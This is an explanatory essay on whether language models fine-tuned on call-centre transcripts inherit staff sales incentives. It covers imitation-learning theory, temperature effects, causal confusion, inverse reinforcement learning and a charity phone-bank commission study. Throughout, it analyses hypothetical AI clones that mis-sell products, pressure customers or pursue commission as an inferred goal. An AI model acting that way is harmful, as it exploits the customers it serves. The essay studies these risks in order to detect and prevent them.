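# Behavioral cloning and the incentives of the people it imitates

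## What behavioral cloning is, and what it could inherit

Behavioral cloning trains a model to do what people did in recorded examples. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from someone else's behavior instead of from hand-written rules or a score. Engineers have long used it for robots and self-driving cars. Companies now also use it to train language models on records of people at work.

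Suppose a telecom company wants a chatbot for customers who are considering changing or cancelling a contract. It fine-tunes a language model on a year of transcripts from its support staff, which means it trains an existing model further on these transcripts until the model writes the replies the staff would have written. During that year, the staff earned a bonus for every add-on they sold, and managers tracked how long each contact took. Some agents talked customers into insurance they didn't need, and others hurried them off the line. The transcripts contain this behavior alongside good advice, and the question is whether the chatbot inherits it, and in what sense.

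The case is invented, but real systems share parts of it. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) trained a model on human-to-human support chats from a telecommunications company. The main aim was to simulate customers, but the model also learned to play the assistant. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports on Javo, a sales agent that learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations and then dealt with shoppers on 100 live websites. Tannenbaum, who runs the company behind Javo, describes the conversations by language, trade and outcome, but does not say how the sellers in them were paid.

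Some developers limit what their models learn from staff. Writing for the customer-service software company Intercom, Doyle (2025) states in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that the models behind its Fin agent learn from Fin's own conversations and never from chats between human agents and customers. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents already in production, uses human chats only as a reference for wording, and takes the business facts and actions from the automated agent's own records. A design like that could still pass on a pushy tone, but it blocks the more obvious way for a staff decision to push insurance to reach the model.

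### From transcript to policy

The training starts by cutting each record into situations and actions. In a support chat the situation is everything written up to the moment the agent replies, and the action is the reply. One transcript is a demonstration, and the person whose behaviour it records is the demonstrator. What the model has to learn is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. With $s_i$ for a recorded situation, $a_i$ for what the person did in it and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters, training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

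$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. As Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, explain, this turns learning a behaviour into ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded action in the place of the correct label. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the action was a good one. A reply that misled a customer counts exactly as much as an honest reply.

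A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose 100 recorded situations look the same to the model, and staff pushed insurance in 30 of them. A model that pushes with probability $p$ gives those records a likelihood of $p^{30}(1-p)^{70}$, which is highest at $p = 0.3$. So the best-fitting clone pushes insurance 30% of the time, as the staff did. (The rate in use also depends on settings. If the developer has the model always give its likeliest reply, the 30% habit vanishes, while a 60% habit becomes universal.)

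Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it as further training on prompt–response pairs to minimise $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is the sum above with its sign reversed. The prompt $x$ is the situation and the response $y$ is the action. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

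*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents supervised fine-tuning as behavioral cloning. Minimising the loss has the same solutions as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' policy to the model's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. The ideal clone therefore reproduces the demonstrators' policy, including its faults. Minimising the divergence in this direction also tends to leave some probability on everything the demonstrators did, so the model is more likely to keep a rare sales trick than to lose it.

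All this is harmless if the demonstrators are worth copying, which the standard notation implies by calling them experts. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, acknowledge that the method generally does not aim to outperform its expert, and that flawed experts can put bias and error into the data. Theorists have bounded how far a clone can fall short of its demonstrators, but such bounds are relative to the demonstrators' own performance.

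Imitation is seldom the last stage. Developers of assistants usually go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training moves the language model towards higher predicted reward, with a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned version. Zeng and colleagues give the optimum in closed form:

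$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the cloned policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second stage multiplies what the first one left behind. If the people comparing replies notice pressure selling and mark it down, its odds shrink exponentially. If they don't notice, pushy and honest replies earn the same reward and the inherited odds stay where they were.

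Later training can also introduce a sales motive. Javo's second stage favoured seller turns that had preceded a stated purchase intent, a booking or a lead, and a further set of examples taught it limits, such as offering no discount outside the site's policy. On a ten-point benchmark with simulated customers, Tannenbaum reports 5.73 for the base model, 6.51 after imitation alone and 7.01 after the full training. Leaving out the examples that taught limits raised the sales score slightly, to 7.13, but cut the pass rate on a test of following store policy from 73% to 58%. Intercom likewise used reinforcement learning, with real resolution outcomes as the signal, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. If a finished product presses customers, the transcripts are therefore only one possible cause, and attributing the behaviour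 to them requires comparing the model before and after each stage.

### How pay gets into the record

An employer cannot observe everything that makes a support call good, so it tracks a proxy metric, something a computer can count that stands in for good work. Examples include sales and handle time, which is the time an agent spends on one customer contact. The State of Wisconsin (2025), in a handbook for its contact-centre software, includes talk time, hold time and after-call work in handle time, and TechTarget's *average handle time (AHT)* calculates the monthly average by dividing the total of those three by the number of calls answered. An agent who solves problems quickly can have the same six-minute average as one who gets rid of callers.

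*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens when pay follows such a measure. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees a noisy signal of some tasks and nothing of the others, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate times the signal. In the central version, the strain on the worker depends only on the total attention given, not on how it is divided. The worker therefore gives each further hour to whichever task returns most, and if only one of two tasks pays, that task gets all the attention.

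They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide their time as asked. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They prove that the best contract, among those linear in the measure, is a flat fee with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk at all. Any bonus for speed would draw the contractor's attention away from courtesy and detail. For a support agent, sales correspond to punctuality, and sound advice corresponds to attention to detail.

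The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If doing one makes the other easier, the same model implies that the measurable task should be rewarded more strongly. An agent who has to understand a customer's needs to sell anything may give better advice because of the commission, so the fact that an agent was paid a bonus does not establish that the transcripts are distorted. The model predicts the direction of the effect, but its size in real call centres has to be measured.

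Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework also allows for something worse than neglect, which is effort that improves the measure without doing the work. They mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 after passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating. The counterpart in sales is mis-selling, which means selling a product that is unsuitable, misdescribed or not agreed to by the customer. The FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), guidance from what was then Britain's financial regulator, defines it more broadly as a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) repeats that definition and adds that firms and their sales staff historically had strong financial incentives to sell products such as payment protection insurance even to people they did not suit. Of the 22 firms the FSA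 reviewed, 20 had pay schemes with features that raised the risk of mis-selling, though this figure doesn't show how many sales went wrong.

A demonstration's incentive regime is the pay, targets and monitoring the worker was under when producing it. The incentive distortion is the gap between what the worker does under that regime and what would serve the customer.

### Three meanings of "inheriting incentives"

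During cloning, a model is scored only on how well it predicts the record. It has no pay or quota, so it does not inherit the staff's literal incentives. If the company scraps the bonus in January, its agents may sell differently by March, while the chatbot keeps reproducing their old sales behavior until someone retrains it. The model could inherit the distorted actions, the pattern by which distortion rises and falls with circumstances, or an aim such as closing the sale. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

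Given its training objective, behavioral cloning can be expected to copy distorted actions. The FSA listened to a recorded call in which sales staff colluded to overcharge a customer, and one of them said beforehand, "This is going to make my target". A model that learned from enough calls like that would be likely to overcharge in similar ones, even though it had no sales target of its own. Some researchers want this kind of transfer. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of inventory control, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on observed human decisions to stand in for managers of limited rationality. The training loss fell from 1.92 to 0.35, which shows a close fit to the records, but a low average loss does not by itself show that the model learned any particular bias.

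There is good evidence that a clone copied the staff's actions if it mistreats customers at about the staff's rate in comparable situations it did not train on, and more often than the same model did before cloning. Linking the behaviour to pay requires another comparison, with a clone of similar staff on flat wages, because many bad habits have nothing to do with bonuses. *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a bot that apologises by reflex and promises escalation to a queue it cannot access. The post illustrates how imitation can go wrong without any apparent incentive, but it does not measure the effect.

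The claim that a clone also copies the timing of distorted behaviour is stronger than the claim that it copies the behaviour itself. Sales pay often changes abruptly at a threshold, such as a monthly sales total that triggers a larger bonus, and distorted behaviour clusters just before it. The FSA describes an adviser who was about to drop to a lower salary band and rushed six sales through just before the quarter closed, skipping proper steps. Whether a clone can learn this pattern depends on what the record contains. Suppose staff push insurance in 10% of contacts for the first four-fifths of the month and in 40% for the final fifth. If the training text includes dates, the model can learn both rates. If it doesn't, and nothing else reveals the date, the best fit is the average, $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%$, on every day of the month. That clone pushes insurance without reproducing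 the staff's timing, so customers early in the month are worse off with it than they were with the staff.

In practice, other details often reveal the date, such as an agent mentioning an offer that ends on Friday. Zare and colleagues describe how clones rely on incidental cues like this instead of the real causes of an action, so the model might press harder whenever a deadline comes up, at any time of the month. Predicting single replies accurately doesn't guarantee that a clone will reproduce the overall pattern of behavior either. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict each human decision in a task, and points out that small errors per decision can add up over a session until the overall pattern no longer looks human. It also tested a second version with an extra training term for the pattern itself. To show that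 a clone has inherited a month-end effect, one would keep the customer's message fixed, change only the date or the distance to target, and check that the distortion changes as it did among the staff.

People who worry about behavioral cloning usually mean that the model could acquire the expert's aims, which is the claim the records support least directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis separate learning how an expert acts from learning why, and behavioral cloning addresses only the how. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) makes the related point that a learner trained this way never observes what would have followed from actions the expert did not take, so it gets little information about which actions serve which end. The expert's behaviour also doesn't determine the end. The same transcripts could come from agents who wanted the commission, feared a supervisor, or were reading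 out a script. As Zare and colleagues note, one policy can be optimal for infinitely many reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the behaviour, but it can resolve this ambiguity only with extra assumptions.

A model cloned from sales transcripts could inherit the salespeople's aim as well as their habits, because a language model has already read a great deal about salespeople and what they want before fine-tuning begins. "Someone trying to close" may be a simple way to predict thousands of different replies, and a model that relied on it would also apply it to products and channels that the transcripts didn't cover. Experiments could test whether training does this by using cases where the habit and the aim call for different actions. Suppose the staff always used a certain line about a limited offer, and the model now meets a customer who has said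 that any such line will end the conversation, but who would probably buy if left to read the terms. A model that had only copied actions would tend to use the line anyway, while one that had acquired the aim would drop it and try to make the sale another way. It would also have to do so more than the base model does, and more than a clone of staff on flat wages, since a capable model can sell competently when the situation calls for it without having inherited anything from the staff's incentives.

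## What imitation-learning theory predicts

A year of call-centre records comes from many people working under changing targets, and the transcripts seldom show what the targets were. As in the month-end example, the best-fitting model learns an average. Write $\pi_i(a \mid s, c)$ for the probability that worker $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ under incentive regime $c$. If the training text shows the situation but neither the worker nor the regime, the best-fitting policy is

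$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{i,c} P(i, c \mid s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s, c),$$

where $P(i, c \mid s)$ is the share of the records of situation $s$ that worker $i$ produced under regime $c$. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the special case in which every demonstrator has equal weight, while Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let the weights vary with the situation, as they do here. The weights depend on who produced the data and not on how good it is, so an agent who misleads customers and takes twice as many calls as a careful colleague gets twice the say. (Some algorithms try to estimate each demonstrator's expertise and reweight accordingly, but plain cloning doesn't.)

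At a hypothetical sales desk, staff push an unsuitable product in 30% of calls on days when they are under pressure to meet a target, and in 5% of calls on other days. The high-pressure days supply 60% of the data. If nothing in the text reveals which kind of day it was, the clone pushes the product in $0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 20\%$ of calls. If the date reveals the pressure, the clone can reproduce the two rates separately.

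If the company then abolishes the target, staff push in only 5% of calls every day, but the clone still pushes in 20%. A clone that reads the date still pushes in 30% of calls on dates when the target used to be pressing, so it also averages 20% if calls are spread over the month as before. The company would have more control if each training transcript had included a line stating whether a target was pressing. It could then set that line to "no" and might get 5%, provided the model had learned to rely on the line rather than the date.

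*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a formal version of this set-up, in which the expert's action depends on a context that only the expert sees and that stays fixed throughout an episode. The paper's own framework also lets the hidden information change during an episode, as when a supervisor messages an agent mid-call to say the team is one sale short.

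### How closely a clone tracks its demonstrators

The mixture formula describes an ideal clone with unlimited data. A real clone makes errors, and an error early in a call changes the rest of the call. How far can the clone drift from the staff's behavior?

Let a call contain $H$ replies (theorists call $H$ the horizon), give each reply a reward between 0 and 1, and write $J$ for the expected total. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose that at each step, averaged over the situations staff actually reach, the clone's distribution over replies is within $\varepsilon$ of theirs. Imagine a staff call and a clone call running side by side with the same customer, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. While the two calls are still identical, each new reply separates them with probability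 at most $\varepsilon$. By reply $t$ they have separated with probability at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected reward for that reply differs by at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding up the replies gives

$$|J_{\text{staff}} - J_{\text{clone}}| \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

The classic result of this kind comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). As *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it, if a clone picks a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$, its total cost over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H^2$ more than the expert's, for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. The cost can represent poor work, but it can also represent harm to the customer, even if the expert didn't care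 about that harm and the company didn't measure it. Because one minus a cost is also a cost between 0 and 1, an accurate clone can't do much more harm than the staff or much less.

(The version with total variation suits mixed staff better than a count of disagreements. A perfect clone of people who push in 20% of calls would disagree with a fresh draw of their behaviour in $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of calls, purely by chance. Its total-variation error is zero.)

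For a harm that counts at most once per call, the same argument gives the tighter limit $\varepsilon H$, because the chance that the two calls ever separate is at most $\varepsilon H$. With ten replies and an error of 0.1% per reply, a clone of the staff who push in 20% of calls must push in between 19% and 21% of calls. With an error of 3% per reply, the range is 0% to 50%, which guarantees little. A clone with the higher error rate might push less often than the staff, but the theory doesn't make that more likely than pushing more often.

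Theorists disagree about how seriously to take the $H^2$. Intuitively, a learner who makes one mistake ends up in a situation the expert never got into, has no example to follow there, and makes more mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's does grow this fast on some problems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$, since the gap can't exceed the total reward. It proves that no algorithm beats quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can question the expert during training.

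That worst case may say little about language models, however. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the usual log-likelihood objective of language models, and compare whole sequences instead of single steps. Their expert is an arbitrary policy, "not assumed to be optimal". If it always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

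$$J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{clone}} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon has gone from the formula. It comes back through $R$ if every reply can earn something, and through $|\Pi|$ if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. Earlier quadratic results covered learners of that second sort, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every reply.

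A mixed sales desk doesn't always do the same thing in situations that look the same in the transcript. For such experts, Foster and colleagues show that the gap shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. Halving the gap then takes about four times as many calls instead of twice as many. But there is still no penalty for longer calls when the harm is once-per-call. Engineers would see this as good news about cloning, but it is bad news for customers of a desk with bad habits, because the clone needs less data to reproduce those habits reliably.

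Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between clone and expert did not grow with the horizon. It did grow in a small language task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert. The theory also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where it can't, in which errors can again amplify over a sequence. This amplification is avoidable in principle, but the paper finds a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can improve on next-token prediction.

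One standard remedy for drift is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced. The clone acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the clone is retrained with those answers added to the data. This fixes errors that come from unfamiliar situations, but if the expert still has a sales target, the corrections will contain the same pushing as the original records. The company could collect the answers from staff on flat pay instead, though that would amount to replacing the demonstrator rather than imitating the old one better.

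### When a clone does better than its teachers

A deployed clone may well not push the product as often as the staff did, because developers often don't sample directly from the probabilities given by the mixture formula. They lower the temperature $\tau$ below one, which means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so that the total is one. If the only options are to push or not, a 20% chance of pushing falls to 5.9% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.1% at $\tau = 0.2$. A low-temperature clone of the invented sales desk would therefore hardly ever push the product, and would treat customers better than the staff did.

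The clearest demonstration that this can happen comes from chess. Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a rating cut-off. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model sampling from its learned distribution never beats its best teacher, because the reward of a mixture is an average of the teachers' rewards and an average can't exceed its largest term. Sampling at low temperature removes this limit by turning the mixture into a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder gets as many votes as the sensible move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. For the model with the 1000 cut-off, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15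 percentage points per position on average, and much of the gain came from a small number of positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too alike, and found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset.

Variety matters just as much in the later work by Abreu and colleagues. They built a network of facts about fictional entities, gave simulated experts partly wrong copies of it, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The experts' mistakes were independent because the experimenters corrupted each copy separately and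 at random. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a majority vote is unreliable when they do.

A sales target gives everyone on the desk a reason to err in the same direction at the same time. If staff push in 60% of comparable calls, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the clone push in 69%. Low temperature therefore removes rare distortions but strengthens those that occur in most calls.

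Which option is likelier also depends on what information the clone has. Suppose staff on the invented desk pushed in 70% of calls on pressed days instead of 30%, with everything else unchanged. They would then push in $0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 44\%$ of all calls. Without the date, a clone that always takes the likelier option would never push. With the date, it would push in every call on pressed days, or 60% of all calls, so adding accurate context to the records would make the clone more harmful, and worse than the staff.

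In a language model, replies with the same meaning compete separately if their wordings differ. Suppose 30% of replies are the same scripted pitch, word for word, and the other 70% are honest replies spread evenly over ten phrasings, at 7% each. The pitch is then the most likely single reply. Models choose token by token, so the outcome depends on where the phrasings diverge, but if each opens with a different word, a model that always takes the most likely token will give the pitch every time. The model can therefore adopt a distorted habit found in only a minority of replies, as long as that habit is more uniform than the alternatives. Companies create this uniformity when they give their sales staff a script.

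Further training on the model's own consensus doesn't correct a wrong majority answer either. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses vision-language models that adapt to a single question by rewarding answers that match the most common one. If that answer starts with a probability of at least 75%, and the model draws 32 samples per round, it has at least a 98% chance of staying the most common through ten rounds, whether or not it is right. The result doesn't apply to adaptation across a whole test set, where learning from one question can help with another.

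Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to outperform the people it imitates, one that doesn't require their errors to be independent. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cooks write most of the text about food, a model that imitates all of them will be good at both. For two experts, they prove that this requires the expert who does better in a situation to supply, on balance, more of the records of it. Commission can reverse that relationship by leading the agent who does worse to produce more of the records. In a hypothetical case, two agents take equal numbers of calls. The one on commission brings up insurance in 80% of calls and misdescribes it in half of those. The salaried one brings it up in 20% and misdescribes it in 5% of those. The commissioned agent therefore supplies four-fifths of the records in which insurance comes up, and the clone misdescribes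 it in $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 41\%$ of the calls where it comes up. If each agent had supplied half of those records, the rate would have been 27.5%.

### Causes the transcript leaves out

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for an action, a failure usually called causal confusion. The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking, not its cause. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked.

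In an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a model that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove worse. It had 6.49 collisions against the other model's 3.38, and covered 145 units of distance against 269. Testing only on held-out demonstrations would have missed the harm done by the extra information.

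In the call records, the date is like the dashboard light. It correlates with pushing only because of the target, which the transcript leaves out. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a close parallel, where a compass reading correlates with an expert's turns because the wind affects both, and the learner sees the compass but not the wind. A clone that relies on the date would do better on held-out calls from the same year, and the mistake would show up only once the company changed the target.

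De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the possible causes, then find the right subset by experiment. They either ask the expert about selected situations or run the network on candidate subsets and see which gets the most reward. The second option can go wrong on a sales desk if the reward is sales, because the experiment will then select whichever cue sells best, and that could well be the distorted one.

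There is also no general fix for the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that each known instance has needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert, and that nobody has shown one of these fixes working on another instance. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis, with some blaming the shift in situations that the clone's own actions cause rather than confusion about causes. One of the paper's examples is the copycat problem, where a policy learns to repeat its previous action. A sales clone could easily learn this, because agents who have pitched once in a call are probably more likely to pitch again.

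*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a different failure, in which a model takes its own output as evidence about the world. In its minimal example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is then trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on what the expert was told. It opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because the chosen box did in every record it has seen.

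A clone trained on sales records can therefore turn good selling into mis-selling with no incentive involved. Say 10% of customers need a certain policy, and honest agents recommend it to exactly those customers after checking a file that the transcript doesn't include. If nothing in the conversation hints at the need, the clone recommends the policy to a random 10% of customers, and nine in ten of its recommendations are wrong. It then assures the customer that the policy fits, as an agent who had seen the file would. A clone of staff on flat pay would do this too, so an auditor would need to compare it with a clone of staff on commission before blaming the commission.

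The target-day example shows how the mechanism applies to a motive. Suppose a call offers two chances to push the product, and staff take each chance independently, with probability 30% on target days and 5% on other days. The clone pushes at the first chance with probability 20%. A transcript that contains a first push comes from a target day with probability $0.18/0.20 = 90\%$, so the clone pushes again with probability $0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 27.5\%$. The clone has no target, but after its own first push it persists almost as often as staff do under pressure, even on days when staff have no target. In this case its overall rate of pushing twice still matches the record, since staff also do so in 5.5% of calls.

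Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$, which means that choosing action $a$ provides no evidence about the hidden cause $\theta$, and the model should learn only from what happens next. Under that rule, the probability of a second push would stay at 20%. The problem also disappears if the model sees what the expert saw, which for a support bot means the customer's file. Access to the file would fix the honest desk's clone but not the distorted desk's, because the distorted desk's training data includes agents pushing the product despite what was in the file.

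### Whether inferring the staff's goals would help

If copying the staff's actions also copies the distortion in them, perhaps a system should instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the staff were trying to achieve, and pursue that. A reward inferred this way can carry over to new situations, and a system that pursues it isn't limited to its teachers' level of skill.

But the staff may have been trying to earn commission. Most methods for inferring goals from behavior assume that people choose actions that serve their goals, perfectly or with some random error. If agents push an unsuitable product whenever a bonus is near, such a method may well infer, perhaps correctly, that their goal is the bonus. A system that then pursued this goal competently would have no reason to stop at 30% of calls. It would be worse for the customer than a clone, because it would push the product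 wherever doing so paid, including in calls where a human agent held back out of tiredness or conscience.

A method that assumes the wrong model of how people choose can also infer the wrong goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the behavioural models most common in this research. For each model, it works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. It describes the relation between what people want and what they do as "practically impossible to fully capture with a simple model".

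Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's goal and way of choosing cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and bias. Observation gives at best the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

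A sales agent's behavior can be explained in at least two ways. The agent may want commission and pursue it sensibly, pushing a product only when a target is near, or may want customers to be well served but judge badly under pressure. Both accounts predict that the agent will push the product 30% of the time on pressed days and 5% on the rest. Yet a system built on the first account would push the product as often as it paid, while one built on the second would never push it. Watching the agent under more pay schemes wouldn't settle which account is right, because either can be made to fit the new observations by adjusting its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity, unlike the more familiar kinds in inverse reinforcement learning, does not necessarily go away as one observes the person in more environments.

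Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't help. The simplest pairs of planner and reward for any policy include useless ones, such as an agent who wants nothing and happens to follow the policy, or one whose only wish is to follow it. They also show that, for any pair, the behaviour stays the same if the reward is reversed and the planner is changed to seek the worst outcome instead of the best. An agent who skilfully pursues commission therefore looks the same as one who hates commission and is perfectly inept at avoiding it, and the second description is only slightly longer than the first.

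The claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones is open to dispute. It rests on qualitative reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Much the same reasoning would seem to show that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, yet they do this quite well. The sensible pair could also turn out to be the simplest one that produces the behaviour. But the mirror image does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity alone to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

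In practice people do make such judgements, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. A company could supply some of its own, such as a rule that anything staff do only when a target is near counts as error, not preference. That rule would work for the invented desk, except for the 5% of calls in which staff push the product when no target is near.

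Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a machine that serves the human it observes, so that human's true reward is the right thing to find. A support bot learns from agents but serves customers, so even if the company understood the agents' motives perfectly, it would not know what a given customer needed. Evidence of that need has to come from the customer's side of the call or from what happened to the customer afterwards.

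## Call-centre studies of pay and targets

The examples so far used invented sales desks and mis-selling rates. Economists and operations researchers have measured what real telephone staff do under different pay schemes and targets. None of them trained a model, but their figures give an idea of how much distorted behaviour a company's call records might contain.

Two of the studies assigned pay at random. People who enjoy hard selling may look for jobs with commission, so a comparison without random assignment would mix up the effect of the pay with the kind of person it attracts. Both studies took place in charity fundraising, where callers ring people to ask for money, so their figures are only a rough guide to support desks, where customers ring for help.

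### Commission at a charity phone bank

The working paper *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers* (Gallen, Gallen and colleagues, 2016) describes a fundraising drive by 30 students for a large American charity. The students rang past donors who had not given in the previous three years. Donors only pledged a sum over the phone, and the organisers then posted them a card and a return envelope. Some callers earned a flat $10 an hour. The others earned 40% or 60% of the amount pledged, and some of them also earned 20% of what the same donors later gave. Callers on commission never earned less than the minimum wage. The researchers assigned the call lists at random, so both groups rang similar people.

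Paying callers commission raised pledges by 22 cents per call, almost half of the overall average of 48 cents. But with each donation capped at $375, calls by commissioned staff brought in about 17% less money. This fits the multitask model, since the callers' pay depended mainly on pledges.

The drop in donations is less certain than the rise in pledges. Without the cap, commissioned callers raised more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Gallen and colleagues attribute it to one very large gift. With the cap, the drop is statistically significant only after adjustments that include the callers' experience. The averages in the paper also imply that about two-thirds of the capped total came from people no caller had spoken to. People who pledged gave only about 34 cents for every call made, so unpaid pledges alone can't explain a drop of 46 cents per call.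 Commissioned callers may have discouraged people who would otherwise have given later, but chance could account for part of the drop.

The recordings are better evidence of what a clone would learn. Microphones under the desks recorded the callers, and transcribers coded 13,612 calls for breaches of two rules posted on the walls and at every desk. Callers were to ask only the person on the list for money, and never to press a reluctant donor with a line such as "why don't I just send you a pledge card for $20". Callers on flat pay asked the wrong person in 0.51% of calls and pressed a reluctant donor in 1.46%. Commission raised these rates by about one and two percentage points respectively. These estimates imply that both breaches more than doubled, though Gallen and colleagues write that rule-breaking nearly doubled.

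The paper describes these figures both as shares of all calls and as shares of answered calls, so it isn't clear which they are. Only 23% of calls reached a person. If the figures are shares of all calls, commissioned callers pushed in about 15% of their conversations, not 3.5%.

The organisers also kept supervision light. An experimenter sat in the room with a book or a laptop, facing away from the callers so that they would feel free to break the rules. A call centre with active supervisors would probably have fewer breaches at the same commission.

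Pay affected who did the work as well as how they did it. Of the people assigned to flat pay, 80% made calls, compared with 67% of those assigned to commission, and among commissioned callers the better ones stayed longer. The experiment therefore can't show how a given person would have behaved on different pay. This matters less for studying what a company's records contain, because commission affects them partly by changing who stays. Commissioned callers also made 25 to 34 more calls per shift, where the average was about 150, which would give them extra weight in a training set.

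The callers sat in one room and could overhear each other. Gallen and colleagues estimate that when all of a caller's coworkers moved from flat pay to commission, that caller became 60% more likely to ask the wrong person for money, with the caller's own pay held constant. Pushing and working faster did not spread in this way. The researchers suggest that asking the wrong person is easy to pick up because it needs no change to the script, whereas pushing takes some nerve. The finding is tentative because it comes from 30 people and only this outcome, of the seven studied, showed a consistent effect.

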